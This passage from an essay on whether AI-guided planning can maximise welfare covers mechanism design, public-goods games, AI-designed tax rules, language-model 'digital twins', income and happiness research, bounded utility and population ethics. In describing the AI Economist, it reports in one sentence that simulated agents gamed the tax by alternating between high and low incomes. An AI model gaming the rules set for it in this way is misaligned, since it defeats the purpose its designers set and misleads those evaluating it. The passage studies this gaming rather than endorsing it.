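A Groves mechanism could obtain the whole gain from trade, but only with a subsidy. To keep both sides honest, it must charge the buyer *c*, the lowest value at which the buyer would still have got the good, and pay the seller *v*. Each trade then costs the mechanism *v* − *c*, which averages 1/6 per pair, as much as the whole gain. A flat fee of 1/12 from each side would cover this cost, but a buyer's expected benefit is only *v*²/2, so buyers with a value below about 0.41 would rather not take part.

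Without a subsidy or compulsory fees, the best mechanism allows a trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. It can be quite simple. The buyer and the seller write down sealed offers, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.52, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 between them. The average gain is

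∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the 1/6 available. The traders miss 44% of all worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the least to gain. A superintelligent mediator could do no better if all it knew about the two values was what the traders chose to reveal.

The loss is negligible in a large market, such as the one for wheat. In a well-designed auction, doubling the number of buyers and sellers cuts the share of the gains they lose to roughly a quarter. The loss matters more when two companies depend on each other, or when one landowner can block a railway. For shared projects, larger groups can make the problem worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone must agree to pay towards a project whose cost grows with the group, the chance that it goes ahead can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the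 project is worth its cost.

A government could pay the subsidy, but it would have to raise the money, and most taxes discourage some worthwhile activity. It could also compel people to take part, as it does when it taxes them to build a road. The remaining option is for an AI to observe people's values directly. Rough information might be enough. If the buyer's value were known only to be above 0.6 and the seller's below 0.5, a fixed price of 0.55 would always work.

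Observing people to learn their preferences can invade their privacy, because the best evidence of what something is worth to them is in their messages, searches, bank accounts and medical records. If the seller obtained the AI's estimate of what the buyer would pay, he could charge her almost exactly that amount and take nearly the whole gain. The trade would still be efficient, but she would have given up her privacy for almost nothing. Zou includes surveillance and political power among the dangers of comprehensive AI planning. People who know an AI is watching can also mislead it. A buyer might stop searching for a house she loves so that she seems less keen, which brings back the problem of false reports.

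### Well-informed people and bad results

Honesty and full information still don't guarantee a good result. Suppose four people have 10 coins each and can put any number of them into a fund, which grows by 60% and is then shared equally. If everyone puts in everything, each person ends up with 16 coins. But a coin in the fund returns only 0.4 coins to the person who put it there, so each person does better by keeping every coin, whatever the others do. If they all keep their coins, each ends up with 10.

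If each person had a loyal and perfectly informed AI adviser, all four advisers would recommend keeping the coins. The wide spread of AI that Goldfarb expects would not solve this problem unless the advisers could make binding agreements, so that each could promise to contribute if the others did.

Market prices also leave out some of what people value. Mises noted that someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable could not include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through effects such as lost tourism. The builder gets the revenue while the neighbours lose the view, just as a person who keeps a coin instead of contributing it gets all of it while the group loses the growth it would have produced.

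Other coordination problems are easier. If a whole town would prefer a new payment system but no shop wants to switch first, an AI could solve the problem by announcing a date for the change. An announcement isn't enough for the fund, because the group has to change the rules for sharing the money.

### Rules designed by AI

Researchers have let AI design such rules since at least 2020, when a team at the software company Salesforce presented the AI Economist. In its main simulation, four AI agents with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Another AI set their income tax rates to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. Its rates scored 16% higher on this measure than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The agents learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes, an early example of the gaming that Zou warns about.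 When human players replaced the agents, a modified version of the AI's tax schedule scored about as well as the Saez formula.

Google DeepMind's "Democratic AI" (2022) let the players decide more of what the AI should aim for. Groups of four people put coins into a fund that grew by 60%, and an AI decided how to share it out. The players usually started with unequal amounts. Each group tried two rules for sharing the fund and then voted for one. The AI trained on simulated players that imitated real ones, and its only aim was to win votes. Arrow's theorem limits how well a group can combine rankings of three or more options, so it doesn't apply to a vote between two rules.

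Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and the other three with 2 each. If they all contribute everything, the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The "libertarian" rule pays each player in proportion to what they put in, so the rich player gets 16 and the others 3.2 each. An equal split gives everyone 6.4, which leaves the rich player worse off than if he had kept his coins. The AI's rule partly made up for the unequal start and gave little to those who held back. It won a majority against these two rules and against a third, which paid people according to the share of their own coins that they contributed. But when three of the four voters are poor, favouring them is an obvious way for an AI to maximise votes. The players also risked only small sums, for a short time.

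In 2025 some of the same researchers published a study of a shared resource that players could run down. An AI planner handed out resources, and the players chose how much to give back. The planner learned to give more when the pool was full and to temporarily cut off players who kept too much. This produced a larger and more equal surplus than the standard rules did. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that players could understand, and they liked it better.

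In the *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues used language models to simulate both a tax planner and up to 100 workers, whose ages, jobs and incomes were drawn from American census statistics. The workers decided how much to work under a given tax, while the planner proposed changes to the federal tax brackets and revised them based on the results. The planner's taxes produced higher total welfare than the Saez formula, and letting the simulated workers vote regularly on who should be the planner raised welfare further. The experiment involved no real workers, so the result depends on whether language models respond to taxes as people do.

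*Deep mechanism design* points out that the same kind of limit applies to any simulated test of a policy. Simulated people would still be especially useful for premise 3, because a planner could ask them millions of questions without bothering anyone.

The evidence on how well language models stand in for real people is mixed. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people repeated those answers two weeks later. A 2025 project led by researchers at Columbia University ran 19 new studies on people and on their "digital twins", language models supplied with each person's earlier answers. The correlation between a person's responses and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences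 between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. A planner could still learn something from the twins about how an average person might react to a tax, but very little about what a particular person wants.

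## What a standard of living measures, and whether one person's welfare has a ceiling

Premise 4 is that a standard of living tracks welfare and that a society can maximise it. If this is true, a planner can focus on supplying goods and services without asking what makes a life go well. The premise is easiest to test for a single person, because the test doesn't require adding one person's welfare to another's.

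The most common measure of living standards is GDP per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. It leaves out leisure, health and safety, and it includes output that may benefit no one. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) argues that if superintelligent AI ran firms for the sake of growth, GDP could keep rising through trade in online services without benefiting people.

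Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, start from consumption and add some of what GDP leaves out. They imagine someone who is about to live a whole life as a random member of a country's population. They then ask what share of American consumption would make an American life equally attractive to that person. In the simplest version of their model, the expected welfare of a life is

*e* × (ū + log *c* + *v*(ℓ) − σ²/2)

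Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v*(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and ū is a constant that helps set how good it is to be alive at all. The variance of the logarithm of consumption, σ², measures inequality. Inequality lowers the total because someone who might turn out rich or poor has more to lose from being poor than to gain from being rich.

| 2005 | France | United States |
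|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy in years | 80 | 77 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality of consumption (σ) | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add roughly ten percentage points to the French figure, which ends up at 92% of the American one. Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow studied in detail, their measure typically differed from GDP per person by about 35%, although the two had a correlation of 0.98. GDP per person therefore ranks countries in roughly the right order but is a poor guide to the gaps between them.

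The improved measure still omits illness, the natural environment and political freedom. It also applies one set of preferences to everyone and includes no evidence about how people feel.

### Income and happiness

Surveys can provide evidence about whether one person's welfare has a ceiling. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood stopped improving once their household income passed about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at that moment, found no such plateau.

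The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's 1.7 million responses together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness levelled off at an income of about $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20% of people. They suggested that money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement and depression. For everyone else, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income added about the same amount of happiness. They traced the earlier plateau to yes-or-no questions, which could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

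Two researchers who noticed that the $100,000 threshold was an assumption have since drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, searched for the best-fitting threshold, placed it at around $200,000, and found that happiness was flat above it for happy and unhappy people alike. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, let the curve take any shape and found no strong evidence of flattening, even among the unhappy. Arslan also points out that there are few data above $200,000, where Bennedsen's plateau lies.

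Newer evidence favours the view that happiness keeps rising with income. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with about 2,200 wealthy people and found that the wealthy were substantially happier. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he says that if money ever stops making a difference, the point is probably much higher than people thought. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used algorithms that could fit any curve, and they also found a nearly logarithmic relationship between income and wellbeing. None of these studies shows that the money caused the happiness.

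The effect is small in any case. Killingsworth and colleagues report a difference of about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That is about four doublings of income, so each doubling is associated with about 1.2 points. If the pattern held and incomes rose about 8,700-fold, as far as the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow, they would double 13 times and people would gain about 16 points. If incomes rose in step with the Sun's whole output, the gain would be 54 points. Anyone who already scores above 46 could not gain that much on a 100-point scale, and roughly 85% of Killingsworth's participants averaged more than about 50.

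So either happiness eventually stops rising with income, or it keeps rising and the scale stops recording the increase. Surveys are bad at distinguishing the two, because the step from 6 to 7 may not represent the same gain in happiness as the step from 9 to 10. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found in experiments that most people space their answers fairly evenly. They then recalculated the results of more than 80 papers assuming slightly uneven spacing. The direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but the relative sizes of effects often changed a lot. The finding that richer people are somewhat happier therefore probably holds, but it remains unclear whether happiness levels off at high incomes.

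People may also change how they use the scale as the world changes. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had grown much richer without reporting more happiness. One explanation of this "Easterlin paradox" is the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to better conditions and return to a personal baseline. If this adaptation were complete, no rise in living standards could improve anyone's mood for long, but *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* notes that unemployment and marriage can have lasting effects, so baselines can move. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) proposes that people kept raising their idea of the best possible life. After correcting for this, the paper finds that American well-being rose along with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s.

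Comparisons between countries are also evidence against a perfect hedonic treadmill. In *Economic development and emotional well-being*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) studied 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. A country with twice the GDP per person scored about 0.6 points higher for daily emotions and 0.9 higher for life satisfaction, on scales from 0 to 10. Income probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which shrank when they adjusted for how much people trust one another. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, well-being rose little or not at all with GDP over the period. People can also be satisfied with their lives on low incomes, as Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) report in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*.

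### Bounded and unbounded utility

Economists who study very rich futures have to assume some shape for the curve. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard one:

*u*(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here *u*(*c*) is the welfare from a year of life with consumption *c*, and γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log *c*. Being dead counts as zero welfare, so ū has to be large enough to make life worth living.

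When γ is 2, the formula simplifies to ū − 1/*c*. If today's consumption is 1 and ū is 5 (a number chosen for illustration), today's welfare is 4. As consumption grows, 1/*c* shrinks towards zero, so welfare approaches 5 but never reaches it. The table compares this case with two others, adjusting ū so that each starts at 4.

| Consumption compared with today | Welfare if γ = 1 | Welfare if γ = 1.5 | Welfare if γ = 2 |
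|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 times | 4.69 | 4.59 | 4.50 |
| 10 times | 6.30 | 5.37 | 4.90 |
| 1,000 times | 10.91 | 5.94 | 5.00 |
| Growing without limit | No limit | 6 | 5 |

If γ is 2, raising a person's consumption to ten times today's level gives them 90% of the welfare that growth could ever add. Even if the physical ceiling is billions of times higher, reaching it would add at most the remaining 10%. If γ is 1, welfare keeps rising with consumption, so only physics limits it. But raising consumption by a factor of 1.9 × 10¹³, the most the Sun's output allows, would raise welfare only from 4 to about 35.

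Jones sets ū from the value Americans place on their lives, about $250,000 per year of life, or six times the average person's annual consumption. With γ at 2, this makes welfare 6 today and at most 7, so even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only a sixth.

A lot therefore depends on γ, and the evidence for any particular value is indirect. Some of it comes from people's attitude to risk. Suppose someone is offered a coin toss that would halve their consumption for life on tails and raise it for life on heads. With γ at 1, they should accept if heads would more than double their consumption. With γ at 1.5, heads would have to multiply it by about 2.9. With γ at 2, they should refuse however large the increase, because tails would lower their welfare by one unit and heads would always raise it by less than one. The blog post *Modifying Jones AI dilemma model* puts people's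 measured γ at around 1.5, which implies a ceiling. But nobody has observed people choosing between a hundred and a thousand times today's consumption, and the curve could have a different shape there.

The happiness surveys suggest a γ near 1, but only if each step on the answer scale represents the same difference in happiness. Capra and Kniesner (2025) conclude in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* that the 2023 reanalysis shows extra income is worth no less to the rich than to the poor. This seems to confuse income with its logarithm. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, an extra $1,000 adds about a tenth as much at $200,000 as at $20,000.

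Jones also has a moral reason for preferring a γ above 1. If γ is 1 or less, a society should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, and he finds this unappealing. Many people will agree, but their agreement is evidence about which gambles seem reckless, not about how much a very rich person gains from consuming more.

Longer life can add more welfare than higher consumption because welfare grows in proportion to years lived, while each increase in consumption adds less than the last. In the illustrative case with γ at 2, a person who lives for 80 years at today's consumption gets 4 units of welfare a year, or 320 in total. Unlimited consumption would raise the total to 400. At today's consumption, living to 100 would also raise it to 400, and living to 160 would raise it to 640. In Jones's calculations with γ at 2, a society should accept at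 most a 7% risk of extinction to gain infinite consumption, but up to 30% if the same technology also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The comparison assumes that the later years are as good as the earlier ones, so it only supports extending healthy life.

### Positional goods

The formula also treats a person's welfare as independent of what other people have. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that this is false for positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on other people having less. Standing on tiptoe gives one spectator a better view, but if all the spectators do it, they are less comfortable and none of them sees better.

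Some positional goods consist of rank. In a chess club with ten members, the average rank is 5.5 however well they all play. Others consist of exclusive access. If 1,000 families want one of the 100 houses on a lake and everyone's income doubles, the houses cost more and 900 families still go without. A technologically mature civilisation could dig more lakes, or simulate the view so well that nobody could tell the difference. That would satisfy families who want the view, but not those who want a house because others can't have one.

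People's comparisons with those around them also complicate the survey evidence. Suppose that a person's welfare is log *c* + log(*c*/*a*), where *c* is their own consumption and *a* is the average consumption of the people around them. If one person's consumption doubles, their welfare rises by 2 log 2. If everyone's doubles, the second term doesn't change and each person gains only log 2. A survey that compared rich and poor neighbours would then make growth look twice as beneficial as it is.

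A society can weaken this limit by having more contests. Ten people with ten different hobbies can each be the best at one of them, but this works only if they don't mind being worse than others at the other nine.

### Being needed

People also value being useful to others, and abundance could take this away. In what Bostrom calls "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and look after one another. In "deep redundancy", machines do these things better too, so human effort has no practical purpose.

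Evidence about shallow redundancy comes from people who already live without paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of several such groups. Losing a job lowers people's satisfaction with life by more than the lost income can explain. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die that year, and their risk was still 11% higher 20 years later. Most people who could afford to stop working keep working, including between 85% and 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies.

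Retirement usually goes much better. In one study, about 70% of retirees showed little change in well-being, and nobody fell into a lasting decline. But the 20–30% who feel they were forced to retire fare more like the unemployed. Unemployed people can even become happier when they reach retirement age, with no change in their income or daily routine, presumably because nobody expects them to work any more. Volunteering also helps, even for just an hour or two a week. Chan and colleagues conclude that money alone would not replace what people get from work, but choice and other worthwhile activities can replace much of it.

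These findings are encouraging about shallow redundancy, but they don't extend to deep redundancy. A retired teacher who helps at a food bank is still needed there, and volunteers benefit more when they feel appreciated. It's unclear whether the work would do her as much good if a robot would otherwise do it.

Bostrom thinks many goods would survive even deep redundancy. People could have intense pleasure and experiences of great beauty, and enhanced minds could appreciate more of both. AI could also set people engaging challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". But they might lose the chance to make the world better by their own efforts, which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz considers essential to a meaningful life. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for meaning, even for someone who produces none of it.

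The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing Bostrom's book, objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against each other. Without those weights, nobody can tell whether extra pleasure makes up for lost purpose, and the answer depends on what welfare is.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually group theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

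These theories have similar implications for helping people today. A child with malaria is in pain, wants to be well and is missing school, so treatment would benefit the child under all three. Their implications differ when technology can change experiences or desires directly, as two thought experiments show.

Robert Nozick described the first, the experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It can give you any experiences you like. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In the second, engineers create people who are content with very little, such as a bowl of rice and a sunny wall to sit against.

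| Theory | Life in the experience machine | Life engineered for contentment |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better than real life if it is more pleasant | Goes well if contentment feels good |
| Desire satisfaction | Worse for someone who wants to really write the novel, but not for someone who wants only the experience | Goes well, because the person has everything they want |
| Objective list | Lacks real friends and achievements, though pleasure may be on the list too | Goes badly if it lacks most goods on the list |

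Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine and took this to show that they care about more than experience. A hedonist can answer that people may refuse for reasons other than their own welfare, such as a duty to their children, or because they prefer what they're used to. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and about half of them chose to stay. If reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have wanted to leave.

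The contented people are a harder case for desire theorists. Suppose someone has ten desires and has satisfied seven. Engineers could raise the satisfied share from 70% to 100% by deleting the other three, without giving the person anything new. Counting satisfied desires instead avoids this result but creates another problem, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. If someone gets you addicted to a harmless drug and supplies it free every morning, you have a strong new desire that is satisfied every day, yet you seem no better off.

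A desire theorist could count only the desires that people formed without manipulation. But parents and advertisers also shape what people want, and nobody chooses their first desires. It's hard to find a principle that rules out the engineer's influence but allows the parents'. Objective-list theorists avoid this difficulty, but they have to say that someone's life is going badly even though they are perfectly happy by the wall, and they have to defend their list to people who would write a different one.

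For premise 4, the theories differ most importantly in what they imply about resources. If hedonism is true, altering the brain may be the way to reach the ceiling that uses the fewest resources, and a person could reach it with a standard of living far below today's. If desire satisfaction is what counts, a society can either give people more or make them want less. Goods and services remain essential only for the items on an objective list that require them, such as good health or the means to explore.

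Asking people after their desires have been changed would not settle which theory of welfare is right. Someone might refuse an operation that would leave them wanting only rice and sunshine and then, if it were done anyway, sincerely say it was the best thing that had ever happened to them.

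## How many people the resources should support

Premise 4 is harder to assess when the number of people can change, because a society can use extra resources either to make people richer or to support more people. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Japan's population rose by only 30% while Mexico's tripled. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) ranks 101 countries by the growth of total welfare instead of consumption per person. This moves Mexico up from the 36th percentile to the 88th, while Japan, usually considered a growth miracle, drops to the 32nd.

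### Three answers for one village

Suppose the N people in a village share a fixed supply of goods, R, equally, so each consumes *c* = R/N. Let *c*₀ be the neutral level of consumption, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and let the welfare of a life be ln(*c*/*c*₀). Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare, which roughly matches the happiness surveys. The best N depends on what the villagers want to maximise.

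- **Average welfare.** Every extra person leaves less for the others, so the best population is one.
- **Total welfare**, N ln(R/(N*c*₀)). An extra person adds ln(*c*/*c*₀) but takes goods from the others, which costs them one unit of welfare between them. The population should therefore grow until ln(*c*/*c*₀) = 1. Consumption is then *e* × *c*₀, about 2.7 times the neutral level.
- **Total welfare above a critical level α**, N(ln(R/(N*c*₀)) − α). An extra person now has to bring α + 1 units to be worth adding, so consumption settles at *e*^(1+α) × *c*₀. If α is 2, that is about 20 times the neutral level.

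The table shows the results for a village with enough goods to keep 1,000 people at the neutral level. The highest score under each rule is in bold.

| People | Consumption each (neutral = 1) | Average welfare | Total welfare | Total above a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | **6.9** | 7 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.0 | 150 | **50** |
| 368 | 2.7 | 1.0 | **368** | −368 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

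In both formulas, the best level of consumption doesn't depend on R. If the village found ten times as many goods, the best population under the total view would be ten times as large, with each person no richer than before. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (1997) that, under some mild further conditions, only critical-level rules scale population this way. The total view is the critical-level rule with α equal to zero. A society that followed a critical-level rule up to the physical ceiling would have an enormous population and a fixed standard of living.

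That standard could be low. Adhami and colleagues use the same logarithmic curve and, like Jones, set its height from the value people place on their lives. They put the welfare of an average American in 2006, who consumed $38,000 a year, at 4.87. This implies a neutral level of about $290 a year and a best level, on the total view, of about $790. They put welfare in Ethiopia in 2019 at just under 2, which corresponds to consumption of about seven times the neutral level. Even Ethiopians therefore consumed far more than the total view would recommend for a fixed supply of goods. The dollar figures are shaky because they rely on a curve fitted to Americans, which nobody has tested at such low levels of consumption.

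A low standard of living need not mean a poor life, however. *Optimum population size* gives a formula for the curves with γ above 1, on which welfare has an upper limit. When γ is 2, the total view's best level of consumption is only twice the neutral level, but it already gives a person half the welfare that unlimited consumption could provide.

People also produce goods, so a person living alone would be poor. Greaves expects average welfare to rise with population at first, as people specialise, and then to fall as land runs short. Maximising average welfare would then favour a medium-sized population, and maximising total welfare a larger but still finite one, though nobody knows how large. In one of Greaves's examples, changing a single combination of constants 15-fold moves the best population from 10 billion to 500 trillion.

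### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view, from Derek Parfit, is that it implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, 2006). For example, if ten billion people have a welfare of 10 each, any population of more than ten trillion with a welfare of 0.01 each has a higher total.

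The village doesn't reach the repugnant conclusion, because its total welfare peaks when each person has a welfare of 1. Greaves therefore distinguishes the theoretical repugnant conclusion, which concerns all imaginable populations, from a practical one, which concerns populations that someone could bring about. The total view implies the practical version only under unrealistic assumptions. This makes the view easier to accept as a guide to policy, but not as an account of what makes one population better than another.

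Parfit also showed that people can be led to the conclusion without adding up anyone's welfare. A handout from Pomona College (2021) gives an example. It starts with 100 people with a quality of life of 1 and adds 100 more at 0.4 who take nothing from the first group. The added lives are worth living, so adding them doesn't seem to make things worse. If all 200 people have 0.8 instead, the total, the average and equality all improve, so 200 people at 0.8 seem no worse than 100 at 1. Each further round in the same proportions doubles the population and cuts the quality of life by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about 105 million people at 0.01.

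### Arrhenius's theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) that any ranking that is based only on welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications. One is the repugnant conclusion, and another is the "sadistic" conclusion that adding lives full of suffering can be better than adding lives worth living.

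Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a theorem that doesn't depend on avoiding it. No ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
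2. Raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as raising one other person's welfare slightly.
3. Lowering one person's welfare slightly is at least as good as leaving things alone if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
4. There is some group of miserable lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding that group.
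5. There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones.

The total view breaks the fifth condition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. Arrhenius calls this the "very repugnant conclusion". The average view breaks the fourth condition. If a million people have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −100 barely changes the average, while adding a million people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. The average view therefore ranks adding the one tormented person above adding the million people at 5.

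### What each reply costs

Some people respond by accepting the repugnant conclusion. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that nobody can avoid it without rejecting some other principle. Adhami and colleagues cite a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists that the repugnant conclusion is no reason to reject the total view. But anyone who adopts the total view must also accept the very repugnant conclusion. Giving extra weight to suffering can avoid that, but it requires rejecting one of Arrhenius's other conditions.

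Blackorby and colleagues recommend setting the critical level, α, above the wellbeing of a neutral life, so that adding a person counts as a gain only if their wellbeing exceeds α. Barely good lives then count as losses, which blocks the repugnant conclusion that enough of them would be better than a smaller population with very good lives. But it leads to the sadistic conclusion that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number with good ones. If a neutral life is 0 and α is 2, adding 100 people at 1.8 counts as a loss of 20, while adding one person at −10 counts as a loss of only 12. A higher α protects living standards better but counts more good lives as losses.

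A critical level can also make extinction the best plan. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2024) models a planner who chooses how many generations will live. In one case, the economy starts with 150 units of goods and never grows, and a life counts as a gain only if the person gets more than one unit. The best plan is to support 55 generations at about 2.7 units each and then stop. Nakano and Nishimura call this "altruistic termination", although the people who are never born might have been glad to be alive. In a sufficiently productive economy, the best plan has no last generation.

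Another reply is that we should consider only the people who will exist whatever anyone decides. If the village already has 100 inhabitants, they have no duty to make room for 268 more. *The welfare economics of population* (Broome, 1996) examines the intuition behind this reply, that adding people is neutral in itself, and how hard it is to build into a consistent theory. Suppose a couple could have a child with a welfare of 1 or of 5. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one must be exactly as good as having the other, yet having the child with a welfare of 5 is clearly better. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that the strict version of this reply also gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because climate policy affects who will be born.

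The remaining option is to give up a complete ranking. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) studies rules that replace the single critical level with an interval. Under one such rule, a population is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level from 0 to 2. For the village, this rules out any population below 50 or above 368 but doesn't rank the 319 sizes in between. The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion but gives little guidance. Arrhenius's theorem still applies, because his proof allows for incomplete rankings. The rule violates the fourth condition, which requires that adding good lives be at least as good as adding some miserable ones, because it sometimes makes the two incomparable.

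### Utility monsters and digital minds

All these views assume that people get about the same welfare from the same goods. Nozick's "utility monsters", an extreme case of Ana's advantage over Ben, gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose one human and one monster share a fixed supply of goods, and each doubling of consumption gives the monster *k* times as much welfare as it gives the human. Total welfare is highest when the human gets 1/(*k* + 1) of the goods, which is 10% if *k* is 9 and 0.01% if *k* is 9,999. Switching to the average view or a critical level doesn't change this split, because the number of beings is fixed. As with the grain, a rule that favours the worse-off would reverse the result.

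Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare, and argue that digital minds could become such beings in several ways. They might run thousands of times as fast as a brain and so experience thousands of years in one. Engineers might design them to feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. They might also need few resources to run and be easy to copy. If a digital mind's neutral level were a thousandth of a human's, the village's goods could support about 368,000 of them at a welfare of 1, instead of 368 people.

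*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this list conflates being numerous with gaining more as an individual. The distinction matters for the choice of view because, on the average view, a million extra copies with average lives would add no value, but one being with an extraordinarily good life would. There may also be limits on how much any digital mind can gain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, raises the possibility that welfare depends on clock time, in which case running a mind faster would not increase its welfare. Shulman and Bostrom also assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious.

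People who reject utilitarianism face a version of the problem too. If every digital mind had an equal right to a basic income, a population that copied itself rapidly could exhaust any budget. If each digital mind had a vote, they could outvote humans on how to divide that budget.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as keeping everything. 0.01% of the Sun's output would still give each of ten billion people about a fifth of the energy that all humanity uses now. Whether 90% is right depends on γ. In the earlier example with γ at 1, a person's welfare would be about 25 instead of 35, roughly 73% as much. With γ at 2, the loss would be negligible.

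### Malthus's worry

This section has so far assumed that someone chooses the size of the population. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that nobody would, because he thought the population would grow faster than food production. Scientific American's *Are Malthus's Predicted 1798 Food Shortages Coming True?* explains that he expected this growth to push living standards back towards subsistence after every gain.

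Better technology only delays this, since energy use can't keep growing exponentially for more than a few thousand years. Digital minds could reach the limit much sooner. Ten billion of them, each using as much energy as a person does today, would need the Sun's whole output after 44 years if their number doubled every year. Growth would continue until each individual had only just enough resources to replace itself. That standard of living depends on what reproduction requires, not on whether life is good, so it could be below the neutral level. If it were, the outcome would be a disaster even on the total view, which favours large populations. Shulman and Bostrom add that competition could push wages down to the cost of keeping a machine running, which may be too little to keep a human alive.

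Since Malthus's time, death rates have fallen first as countries modernised, and birth rates have followed. World population growth fell from 2% a year in the 1960s to 1.2% in 2015, according to Greaves. Had growth stayed at 2%, there would be 48 billion people in 2100. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives an expected peak of around 10.5 billion later this century and notes that farmers can already grow enough food for that many.

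This is good evidence about the next hundred years but weaker evidence about the next thousand. If 1% of the population and their descendants kept growing in number by 2% a year while the rest of the population stayed constant, they would be the majority after about 230 years. Digital minds might also have no reason to copy themselves less as they grew richer.

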